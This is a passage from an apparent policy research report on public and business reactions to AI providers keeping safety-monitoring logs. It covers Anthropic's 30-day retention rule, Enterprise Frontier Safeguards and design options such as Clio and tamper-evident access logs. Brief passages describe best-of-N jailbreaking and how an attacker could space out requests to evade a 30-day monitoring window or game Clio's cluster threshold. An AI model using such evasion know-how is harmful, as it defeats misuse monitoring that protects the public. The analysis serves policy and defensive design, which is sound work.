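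Telling people about the sharing worked almost as well as asking for their consent. Scenarios in which users knew about the collection but had not agreed to it scored only 0.4 points below those with consent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas secrecy lowered scores by four points. If users react to oversight logs in the same way, a provider would lose more by hiding a new use than by announcing one without their consent.

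In research on other kinds of data, purpose matters more. The type of threat, the person under surveillance and the length of retention all significantly affected how 1,423 Dutch citizens judged scenarios about intelligence gathering. In a scenario study that Knijnenburg co-wrote, anonymisation and explicit consent made the 157 participants more willing to join research projects that use language models, which agrees with Tran and colleagues.

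### Police referral, advertising and training

Pollsters have asked the general public about policy, but no published survey seems to have asked chatbot users whether they accept logs kept only for safety, or whether they would stop using a chatbot if its provider began referring people to the police.

Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports a survey of 4,005 Canadians, taken a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, that asked whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report users to the authorities. About 32% wanted a duty to report even "potentially illegal" activity, 45% wanted one only where the activity was illegal, and 9% opposed any duty. Among men, 17% of those under 35 chose the broadest duty, compared with 43% of those aged 55 and over.

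The 77% of Canadians who support a legal duty to report illegal activity may not support referral under OpenAI's threshold of imminent harm to others. Such a duty would cover drug deals and tax fraud, which OpenAI's threshold does not. It might also miss someone who describes violent scenarios without breaking any law, as Van Rootselaar may have done. Respondents were answering as citizens, and those who never use a chatbot would give up nothing under such a law.

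In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult US citizens, 62% thought technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' privacy than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, and 20% chose helping the government. For FBI requests, 16% thought companies should never share the data, compared with 31% for requests from the immigration agency ICE.

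The Canadian and American results need not conflict, because people asked about a recent school shooting think of the victims, while people asked about "consumers' data" think of their own phones. Many Americans also accept access with conditions. 55% would let the government monitor a citizen's private social media messages only during a criminal investigation of that person, and 79% supported making platforms notify users of government requests. Most respondents would probably also want OpenAI's promise of notice to cover its own referrals, though YouGov did not ask about this.

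The evidence on advertising is thinner. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 65% found advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% found them acceptable. Their main worry was hidden manipulation, which concerns the answer more than the log. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% of respondents were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training. Discomfort is a mild reaction, and the survey did not measure how many would stop using the service.

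In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 13 of 21 interviewees who used chatbots for mental health support named unwanted sharing with employers, insurers or other third parties as a main concern. Averages over all users may hide the concerns of people like these, who have the most reason to stop using the chatbots.

### Contact-tracing apps

Experiments on contact-tracing apps offer better evidence about willingness to use a monitored system, because researchers could describe a specific app and ask people whether they would install it. Many used conjoint analysis, which varies several features of a product at once and estimates how much each affects people's choices.

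*What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* (Li, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing function creep. Each of 1,963 Americans saw one of 144 versions of an app. Some versions had a warning about hackers, some had a warning that other users might identify an infected person, some had a warning that data "may be stored longer than needed and used for other purposes", and the rest had no warning. People then rated their agreement with statements such as "I will install this app" on a seven-point scale.

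All three warnings made the app seem riskier, but only the one about use for other purposes significantly reduced people's intention to use it, possibly because people see reuse as the operator's choice and hacking as something that could happen to any app. The effect was very small, though. The warning also combined longer storage with new uses, so we can't tell which put people off. Beliefs about the app's health benefits mattered more than beliefs about its risks.

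The operator's identity had mixed effects on acceptance. In the earlier British and American studies that Li and colleagues review, acceptance fell when data went to government agencies in general and rose when it went to health authorities such as the NHS. In their own experiment, city dwellers accepted a large technology company as the operator about as readily as a state health authority, but rural respondents were much less willing to accept the company. *Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), a German conjoint study with 300 participants, supported the privacy-preserving designs that most European countries had chosen.

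### What a coefficient of 5.4 means

*Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhang, Kreps and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 2,000 Americans in June 2020. Each person read a news article about a hypothetical app with six randomly chosen features, and smartphone owners then rated their likelihood of downloading it from 0 to 100. The only feature with a significant effect was storing data on users' phones instead of a central server, which raised the average likelihood by 5.4 percentage points. It made no significant difference whether the developer was Apple and Google, a public health agency, a state government or a university.

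Suppose 1,000 smartphone owners put their likelihood of downloading the central version at 40% on average. If their answers were accurate, about 400 would download it. The decentralised version would average 45.4%, or about 454 downloads. That is 54 more, but about 546 people would still refuse.

However, people may not do what they predict. In the Singaporean survey, the number using TraceTogether was about three-quarters of the number willing to use it. If the same ratio applied here, the gain would be about 40 people instead of 54. A rise of 5.4 points in the average might also mean that everyone became slightly more willing but nobody changed their decision. Under the acceptance condition used earlier, only people close to their limit would switch.

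The 5.4 points also don't measure the value of a promise about purpose, because local storage was a technical limit on the operator rather than a promise. It was described as protecting the data better and giving health authorities less power to analyse it.

Zhang and colleagues also asked separate questions about approval of a tracing app, use of it, and confidence in its data protection. About 42% of respondents supported the government encouraging people to use the app, compared with 57% who supported expanding contact tracing by human staff. An AI company could use the same approach to learn whether its customers approve of safety monitoring but doubt that it will stay within its limits.

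### Monitoring at work

Employees usually have less choice about monitoring than people deciding whether to install an app, so workplace studies tend to measure attitudes, stress and performance instead of refusal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with higher performance.

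This finding should worry an employer who logs every prompt in case it becomes useful. Monitoring burdens staff, and there is no sign that it improves their work when the employer hasn't stated a purpose. But a meta-analysis of this kind mostly compares different monitoring systems, so it can't show what happens when an employer introduces a log for security and later uses it in appraisals.

Employees may also disbelieve the purpose their employer gives. In a dissertation on electronic monitoring, Siegel therefore examines how the purpose employees perceive affects the relationship between monitoring and their stress and work attitudes. Siegel also compares monitoring meant to develop staff with monitoring meant to control them. Some earlier studies found that monitoring could improve well-being and performance when employers used it to support people.

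### What people say and what they do

Survey answers overstated how many people would use contact-tracing apps. *Health Care Students' Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices* cites a study of France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US in which 74.8% of respondents said they would install or keep one. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* reports actual adoption rates for 2021 of 47% in France, 40% in the UK and 39% in Germany. Surveys of adults leave out children and often people without smartphones, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

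Surveys about chatbots seem to err in the opposite direction, with people sharing more than their stated concerns suggest. In Tran and colleagues' sample, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average people doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. In a survey, people can appear public-spirited by predicting that they'll install a public health app, or sensible by saying they worry about privacy, without having to act on either answer.

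People who say they worry about privacy but use a service anyway may still be sincere. Someone with a frightening symptom at two in the morning may care about privacy and still ask ChatGPT, because the benefit is large and the alternative is waiting for a doctor. Actual use can also overstate how much people accept monitoring. One TraceTogether user whom Kang and colleagues interviewed pointed out that she could leave the token at home. Some participants in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), who shared chatbot accounts with other people, opened separate free accounts for a few private conversations.

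Hypothetical scenarios can overstate or understate how people would react to a new use of their logs. Participants have to read about the new purpose in a vignette, while a real provider might put it deep in a privacy policy. But participants also lose nothing when an imaginary insurer receives an imaginary chat, while a real user whose premium rose would be much angrier.

### Governments and AI companies

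Much of the experimental evidence concerns governments. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, ran survey experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia. In all five countries, making people aware that the government might misuse a digital system reduced their support for it. The American experiment, which Karpa describes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, involved a platform that combined facial recognition, video surveillance and government databases. The researchers told some participants that the platform could identify people who had taken part in an unauthorised protest.

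This result probably applies better to police access than to advertising. If an AI company gives the police a list of flagged users, the feared misuse is much the same as in the experiment, because the police can arrest people no matter who collected the data, a power that advertising doesn't involve. Unlike the citizens of a country, ChatGPT's users can switch to a competitor within minutes, so distrust of a company should affect use more than distrust of a government does.

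It also isn't clear whether people trust AI companies or governments more. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 39% had no trust in large AI companies to protect their data, and 48% had none in the US government. Britons seem more comfortable with their security agencies. Tech Monitor reports a survey of more than 3,000 UK adults in which 79% supported these agencies processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, but 28% opposed using personal data to train automated tools that predict behaviour. A provider with customers in both countries can't assume that the same referral policy will reassure them equally.

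### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an AI company puts an oversight log to a new use. Li and colleagues warned people that reuse might happen, and Tran and colleagues asked about sharing that had already happened. Neither team told participants one purpose and then changed it, so their results can't distinguish dislike of the new use from anger about the change.

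A suitable experiment would recruit regular chatbot users and give them a working chatbot for a month. Everyone would read that the provider keeps flagged conversations for 30 days to detect misuse. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups:

- The first group hears of no other use.
- The second learns on the first day that the provider also uses flagged conversations for advertising.
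- The third receives an open announcement of the same use after two weeks.
- The fourth reads after two weeks that a journalist has discovered it, following several small changes that the provider did not announce.

By the end, the last three groups know about the same use and differ only in how they learned of it. Suppose the four groups' average trust in the provider, on a 100-point scale, finished at 60, 50, 45 and 30. The new use would have lowered trust by 10 points, changing the purpose midway by another 5, and concealing the change by a further 15. A provider with these results could avoid half of the loss by being open about the change. If the scores were 60, 32, 31 and 30, openness would hardly help, and the provider would have to give up the advertising to avoid most of the loss.

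The researchers should measure trust, approval and use separately. To measure use, they could end by offering participants a real choice between the monitored chatbot and a slower one that stores nothing, and count how many switch. They would need to avoid actually reusing anyone's conversations, and to explain the deception afterwards.

Such a study would need more people than most of those above. If trust scores varied as much as Tran and colleagues' ratings, detecting a five-point difference between any two groups with 80% power would require about 600 people per group, or 2,400 across four groups. Testing police referral, model training and staff appraisal as well would bring the total to about 7,800, because all four uses could share the first group as their comparison.

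Research on chatbots would benefit from including people who appear in logs without using the chatbot, since nearly all of it asks people about their own conversations. The dental patients whose names ended up in the clinic's log, for example, have never been asked, even hypothetically, what it should be used for.

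## What people and businesses did when monitoring was revealed or extended

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. Some of the first described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other internet companies. The disclosures did not immediately change how the companies' systems worked, but users now knew more about them. This gave researchers a natural experiment, in which an outside event changed what people knew about monitoring, so researchers could study their responses without asking them to imagine a scenario.

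### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), counted visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban. He took the subjects from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His monthly totals ran from January 2012 to August 2014, and he fitted a line that could break in June 2013:

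**views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013**

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so c measures any sudden jump and d any change in the slope. Penney found a sudden fall of nearly 30%. The slope changed too, with traffic rising before June 2013 and declining afterwards. Reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs is legal, so if fear kept people away, the drop was a chilling effect.

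The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. There are only 32 monthly totals, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to some of these articles just before the break, which would exaggerate the drop. The counts also left out phone traffic at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's comparison groups of less sensitive articles help with that problem, because they should also have lost readers to phones but did not show the same break. He also repeated the analysis without the article on Hamas, whose traffic jumped whenever there was fighting in Gaza. The long decline is harder to interpret than the sudden fall, because fear should fade as a story leaves the news, while waning public interest in terrorism would produce the same gradual decline.

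In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches instead. They asked people to rate search terms by how much trouble each might cause with the government and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out. They compared search volumes before and after the disclosures. An early version covered 282 terms in 11 countries. In that version, American searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 points on Google's 100-point index. A later version covered the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that were sensitive on both measures, and part of the decline came from searches about health.

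Google's index measures a term's share of all searches, so it can fall because other searches grew. A fall also doesn't show whether people stopped looking for the information or switched to another search engine. People who switched can still find it, but someone who never looks up a lump may see a doctor too late.

The two studies used different data and found changes in the same direction, so I think the disclosures probably deterred some people. But both studies concern government monitoring, and neither shows how users would react if a company reused their data for marketing.

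### Crime victims and shared fingerprints

American police have long sent the fingerprints of people they arrest to the FBI to check for a criminal history. From 2008, under the Secure Communities programme, the FBI also passed the fingerprints to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with immigration records. The government introduced the programme county by county, so researchers could compare counties that had it with counties that did not yet have it.

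*Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* (2024), by Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst, reports that when immigration enforcement increased, Hispanic victims became about 30% less likely to report a crime to the police, and crimes against Hispanic people rose by about 16%. The researchers think the two are connected, because an offender has less to fear from a victim who won't call the police.

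Police do not fingerprint someone who reports a burglary, so most of these victims were avoiding a database they would never have entered. The reaction extended to citizens, whom the government cannot deport. In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to enrol in food stamps and subsidised health insurance where the programme operated. Enrolment fell most in households that included non-citizens. Neither study can separate the effect of sharing data from that of the deportations that followed, and a neighbour's deportation is surely more frightening than a change in where fingerprints are sent.

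The police could not have seen this in their own statistics. Total reported crime hardly changed, because crime rose while people reported a smaller share of it. Gonçalves and colleagues needed a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. An AI company has the same difficulty, because its logs don't include conversations that people avoided.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

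On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed for a small group of approved users. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said the company would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days. Businesses with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement had to give it up for this traffic or do without the models. The research firm Forrester told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that "there is no opt-out".

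This case comes closest to testing how customers react to safety monitoring itself. Anthropic had not been storing these customers' prompts and outputs, so everything it now kept was kept only for safety. The company announced the rule openly, which makes this an extension of monitoring rather than function creep. Customers were reacting to the new log and to what they feared might happen to it later.

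Besides its general argument about misuse spread over many sessions, Anthropic cited "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. The company also wanted the data to reduce false alarms. When a classifier suspected misuse, the request went to a weaker model instead of Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some of the requests were harmless. In return, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it "for any non-safety-related purpose".

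In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic called its decision to require data logs essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers had already been complaining for two months, so this was easy to predict. Still, a company that wanted the data for commercial reasons would have had little reason to annoy its most valuable customers, so Anthropic's willingness to take that risk is some evidence that its safety reasons were sincere.

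### The objections

Microsoft offered Fable 5 to customers on launch day but did not let its employees use it. *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (Warren, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers were still examining the data retention rule and were mainly concerned about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that, during an investigation, a rival might gain access to material flagged by Anthropic's systems. Warren's story relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft had not commented when it appeared.

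The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. It was worried about any exposure of the puzzles, because a test loses its value once the questions get out, whether through a training run, a thief or a careless employee.

Programmers argued about the rule on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion that lebovic started with a link to Anthropic's policy. Their objections were varied:

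- One pointed out that deletion after 30 days in "almost all cases" could let Anthropic keep data for as long as it liked.
- Another worried about breaches and about trade secrets. This person imagined a classifier for use in unsupported countries that flagged anything written in Mandarin, after which Anthropic could search the text for research ideas without breaking its promise on training.
- Several discussed confidentiality agreements. One thought that most would allow retention just as they allow Gmail, and another had never signed one that did.
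- Two or three said their employers would not permit the model.

Others defended Anthropic, or thought that anyone already sending it an entire codebase had little reason to fear 30 days of storage. Most people who comment on a story like this are annoyed by it, and they can threaten to cancel without doing it. Sales figures would be better evidence, but those from the first few weeks would be useless. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US export-control directive, so for a time nobody could use Fable 5.

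Forrester raised a different suspicion, noting that the 30 days matched a period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release. It concluded that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now adjacent. The inference is weak because the order concerned access to models, not to customers' conversations. But it shows how readily people suspect that a new log will be put to other uses, much as they did when the World Food Programme chose Palantir as a partner.

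### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's concessions

On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR) on its most advanced models. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across stored conversations without showing them to OpenAI's staff. The company mentioned "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, but it didn't name Anthropic. However, OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to make particular models ineligible for ZDR.

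A day later the press reported that Anthropic was preparing to change its own rule. Sophia, writing for Reuters, cited a source who said the company had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers. So OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted the work, though it may have made the news come out sooner. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets a business keep the monitored data in its own cloud account and have its own staff review whatever Anthropic's software flags.

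Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as a reversal. Techzine's *Anthropic lets companies store AI data in their own cloud*, published before the formal announcement, said the main change was where the data was stored, not how long it was kept. The accounts conflict because Anthropic made two concessions, a permanent one that moves the data and a temporary one that drops retention for eligible customers waiting for EFS.

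The temporary concession is narrow. It covers a business's own internal applications, and Anthropic may modify or withdraw it. On Amazon's cloud it runs until 31 December 2026, according to a notice from AWS. Some products built on Claude may also extend it to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Everyone else remains under the rule from June. As of early December 2026, the position was this:

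| Customer | Who holds prompts and outputs | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Business, by default | Anthropic or the cloud provider | At least 30 days |
| Eligible business waiting for EFS | Nobody | Not kept after processing |
| Business using EFS with its own storage | The customer | 30 days, according to Reuters' source |
| Consumer | Anthropic | The usual consumer periods |

The 30 days in the third row are less certain than the rest. Anthropic said its software analyses "a rolling window of traffic" but did not give the window's length, and The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that EFS had reached a public beta by late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) uses "softens",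 which is a better verb for the change than "drops".

When Anthropic launched its next model, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described EFS as giving customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This overstates the privacy, because under EFS the text stays for a while on a server where a thief could find it or a court could demand it from the customer.

Customers on Amazon's cloud seem to have won a concession earlier. In June, Amazon told them that data retained for these models would leave its security boundary, but by late July Anthropic was telling them it would stay inside. When customers use Fable 5.1, Amazon now by default keeps the prompts and outputs itself for human safety review, and doesn't require customers to share them with Anthropic.

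### The June promise and today's wording

Anthropic has changed its policy page since launch day, when the Hacker News user lebovic (2026) shared it under the title *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. All the changes in this table had appeared by late July, before the concessions.

| | 9 June 2026 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
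| When staff may read conversations | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled path, for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| Reasons to keep data beyond 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated flag or a legal duty |

The second row matters most. In June Anthropic named two situations in which an employee could read a conversation. It now gives a flag as one example, which allows for others, and no longer requires the harm to be serious. The last row also lowers the threshold, because software can flag a conversation without a person deciding to investigate.

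None of this shows that Anthropic's staff now read more conversations than they did in June. The company may still use tools that prevent copying, and the new wording may just describe its practice more accurately. Warren reported on 10 June that Anthropic could keep flagged text for up to two years, so the exception for flags was probably not new. The company's page on Covered Models, its name for the models under this rule, still refers to "a safety investigation", so the two pages now differ on when Anthropic keeps a conversation for more than 30 days.

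In its June launch announcement, Anthropic promised not to use retained data for anything unrelated to safety. Neither of the two current policy pages repeats the promise, and the Covered Models page refers readers to the company's general privacy pages for how it uses retained data. The June version did the same, so the referral doesn't show that Anthropic removed the promise. In September the company repeated that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would, but that statement doesn't cover other uses, such as market research. As far as outsiders can tell, the June promise still stands, though Anthropic has not defined "safety-related".

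In June Anthropic explained on the page that the rule did not affect consumer plans because the company already kept their conversations "for safety purposes". In another edit, it later deleted those three words, which made the page more accurate because consumers' saved chats are product records.

### What the businesses wanted

The customers who objected might have feared that Anthropic would reuse their data, or they might have had legal and contractual duties that storage would violate. Some may have disliked any storage at all.

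Most of the published evidence supports the second explanation. Businesses told Anthropic that if another company held their data, they would have to notify all their customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and wanted the reviewers to be their own staff who already had clearance. Willing makes the stronger claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, but the GDPR allows a provider to hold even personal data for 30 days if it has a lawful basis.

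These duties raise c, the direct cost of monitoring in the acceptance condition used earlier, but do not change p, the chance of harmful reuse. Suppose a bank gains b = 20 from the model, would lose h = 100 from harmful reuse, and must spend c = 25 on notices, contracts and audits. It would refuse even if p were zero, so Anthropic's promise about purpose could not persuade it even if it fully believed the promise. Letting the bank keep the data itself might cut c to 5, and the bank would then accept as long as p stayed below 15%.

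Many large businesses welcomed the settlement, even though under EFS somebody still stores the data and Anthropic's software still reads it. Munish Kumar Sharma, identified in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* as the security chief at Wells Fargo, was pleased that the bank's logs would stay under its own encryption keys. For customers like Wells Fargo, the problem was storage by Anthropic rather than storage itself, though this may well not be true of ARC Prize.

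But the settlement doesn't rule out fear of reuse as a motive, because a provider that doesn't hold the data can't easily reuse it. Moving the data therefore lowers p as well as c. A company that distrusts a supplier can also cite its regulators, since that is more polite than admitting the distrust.

In June, Anthropic published praise from Stripe's security chief for the retention rule. In September, it published Stripe's praise for the system that would let Stripe keep its logs in its own cloud. Both statements may be sincere, but they don't show which arrangement Stripe preferred, because Anthropic chose which customers to quote and customers seldom criticise a company in its own announcements.

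### Who could bargain

Anthropic's discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of one financial security group helped set the terms, including when a person could look at the data. These customers had lawyers and could turn to rival suppliers, or refuse Fable 5 and keep using older Claude models under ZDR. They got a temporary exemption in less than three months.

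The June rule changed nothing for consumers on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations, and the September concessions did not extend zero data retention (ZDR) to them. OpenAI's offer also excluded its Free, Go, Plus and Pro users. Consumers who dislike these terms can switch companies or stop asking certain questions, but they cannot negotiate them.

Employees of the businesses that did bargain may be worse off, because EFS sends flags directly to the customer, their employer. Previously, if a worker's harmless question triggered a classifier, a stranger at Anthropic with no say over promotions might have read it. Now a colleague in the security department may read it. Banks may be right to prefer this, but it brings the log closer to being used in staff appraisals, a use that no published case has yet documented.

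### ChatGPT users after the disclosures of 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have measured whether people changed how they used ChatGPT after learning that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, that reviewers could call the police, or that OpenAI had discussed the Tumbler Ridge account months before the shooting. A few people cared enough to try to intervene in the New York Times lawsuit, but that doesn't show whether they used ChatGPT differently afterwards.

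ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing while the preservation order was in force. It had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in early August and 800 million in October. Growth this large could easily hide some avoidance. If the number of users rose by 40% while each had 5% fewer conversations about sensitive subjects, the total number of those conversations would still rise by 33%.

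OpenAI could check whether fear of the preservation order changed what people asked ChatGPT by comparing the plans the order covered with Enterprise and Edu, which were exempt. If it did, the share of conversations about health, legal trouble or sex should have fallen on the covered plans after May 2025, relative to the exempt ones. The comparison would be imperfect because people ask different things at work and at home. It would also have to include users who delete their chats or opt out of training, because they are the most likely to have reacted. OpenAI's published study of ChatGPT use left them out.

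February 2026 would be harder to study because OpenAI began testing advertisements on the 9th, the shooting happened on the 10th, and news of the flagged account followed. If novelists stopped asking ChatGPT for help with murder scenes that month, they might have been afraid of the police, annoyed by the advertisements, or unwilling to write about murder after reading about the children who died.

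## Design evidence: what technical and institutional limits can prevent

For businesses that object to data retention, Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing (PSP). Both build limits on reuse into the monitoring system itself, and simpler designs do too. Each design blocks some kinds of reuse but not others.

### Keeping a score instead of the text

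In the simplest design, a classifier scores each request as it arrives and either blocks it or lets it through. The provider then keeps the score and discards the text. Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) already get roughly this arrangement. Anthropic's temporary ZDR for its strongest models leaves the real-time classifiers running on all traffic and changes only what the company stores and reviews.

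Nobody can train a model on discarded text or produce it in court, but the classifier score remains. OpenAI's option for business customers to keep their content in a chosen region, such as Europe, doesn't cover metadata such as classifier scores, so a score from the Lyon clinic's session could end up on a server in the United States. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's prompt caching, which saves some of a model's intermediate calculations for reuse, can leave encrypted data on a machine for up to 24 hours.

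The drawback of this design is that the provider keeps no history. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. A provider could store the scores and add them up. Say that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. If ten such questions were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance that the account belongs to an attacker to about 1%. That would justify a closer look, but the provider would have no text to review. The questions also aren't really independent, because a security engineer might ask all ten in an ordinary week, and telling the engineer from an attacker usually requires the text.

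### Deleting the text after a short time

A provider with a 30-day retention limit dates each record and runs software that erases records older than that. An efficient method is to encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the limit is reached, which makes every copy unreadable, including backups. Deletion limits what a thief could steal or a new owner could use for advertising.

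Exceptions weaken the protection that routine deletion offers. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some flagged text for longer, and flagged text is what the police or an employer would most want to see. A court can also suspend deletion, as one did in the New York Times case against OpenAI.

Deletion also makes it harder to find the espionage and data extortion campaigns that worry Anthropic. An attacker who knows about the 30-day window can slow down. If someone spreads 60 requests evenly over six months, the window never holds more than about ten of them.

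### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio, the system behind Anthropic's economic research, leaves the conversations where they are and changes what analysts see. It works in stages:

1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts a few facts about it, such as its topic, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar descriptions into clusters.
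3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each cluster, again without private details.
4. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information, and analysts browse the results by topic.

The clinic manager's session might be placed in a cluster called "regain access to locked business files". If the minimum were 50 accounts, an analyst would learn that such requests came from at least 50 accounts, but would learn nothing about the receptionist.

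Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what people talk about, but weak evidence that it can catch attackers, who are rare and may disguise what they are doing.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy by hiding unusual conversations, but it also hides a lone attacker. Clio was better suited to finding the spam network because many accounts behaved alike. To act against such a network, staff have to trace the cluster back to its accounts, so the company must keep data that links the two.

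The threshold can also fail to protect people. With a minimum of 50, someone could open 49 accounts, fill them with chats that resemble a target's, and perhaps push the target's conversation into a published cluster. Clio relies on its filters rather than on differential privacy, which would give a formal guarantee against this by adding enough random noise that one person's data hardly affects the result.

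Clio therefore protects users mainly from curious analysts. A court could still demand the original conversations, or a thief could steal them, for as long as the company keeps them. A provider could reduce that risk by removing names before it stores anything. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. Software like this could probably remove the patients' names from the clinic's log, but it might well leave in the remark about why the receptionist left, which also identifies someone.

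### Controlling who opens a record

Purpose-bound access prevents employees from searching the archive freely. A reviewer enters the number of a flagged case, and the software checks that the case is open and assigned to that reviewer before decrypting only the text for that case. A salesperson has no case number and so cannot read any of the archived text.

The company also needs a tamper-evident log of who opened what, so that it can tell whether anyone has altered the record. For each entry, the software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits even one letter. Each calculation includes the previous entry's hash. If a reviewer opened the clinic's session on Monday and deleted the record of it on Friday, the hashes after Monday's entry would no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the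 latest hash to an outsider, such as a customer or an auditor.

Anthropic calls its access log "tamper-proof", but its description only rules out changes by reviewers and doesn't mention the administrators who run the log. Eligible organisations can add "access transparency audit logs", which should let them check some of this themselves.

An access log can't detect a false reason for access. If a reviewer recognises an ex-partner's name in an assigned case and reads the chat out of curiosity, the log entry will look normal. Access rules also don't restrain the executives who write them. If they decide the sales team needs case numbers, the log will only record the team's visits.

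Secure hardware could make such a change harder to hide. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* describes a system that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep out even the company operating the server. In a process called attestation, the hardware certifies a fingerprint of the code it is running so that outsiders can check which code that is. Meta says this allows it to "enforce purpose limitation guarantees". If an AI company ran its misuse monitor this way, a version that also chose advertisements would have a different fingerprint. Someone would still have to inspect the code, and the company could still release a new version, but users would have a way to notice the change.

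Ansari assesses twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but they count as ready only if the company cooperates and the user has no more than medium skill. None is adequate against a state-level operator determined to defeat it, and Ansari lists subverting attestation among the threats. The ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms in a random sample. The assumption of cooperation is a serious weakness here, because users of a monitored system often need protection from the company that runs it.

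### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS consists of three controls that a business can turn on separately, according to Anthropic. They are storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. With all three on, it works like this:

1. The customer's staff and agents use Claude as usual, at the same price and with the same limits on use.
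2. The record of their activity goes into the customer's account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under the customer's keys.
3. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or activity from a stolen login.
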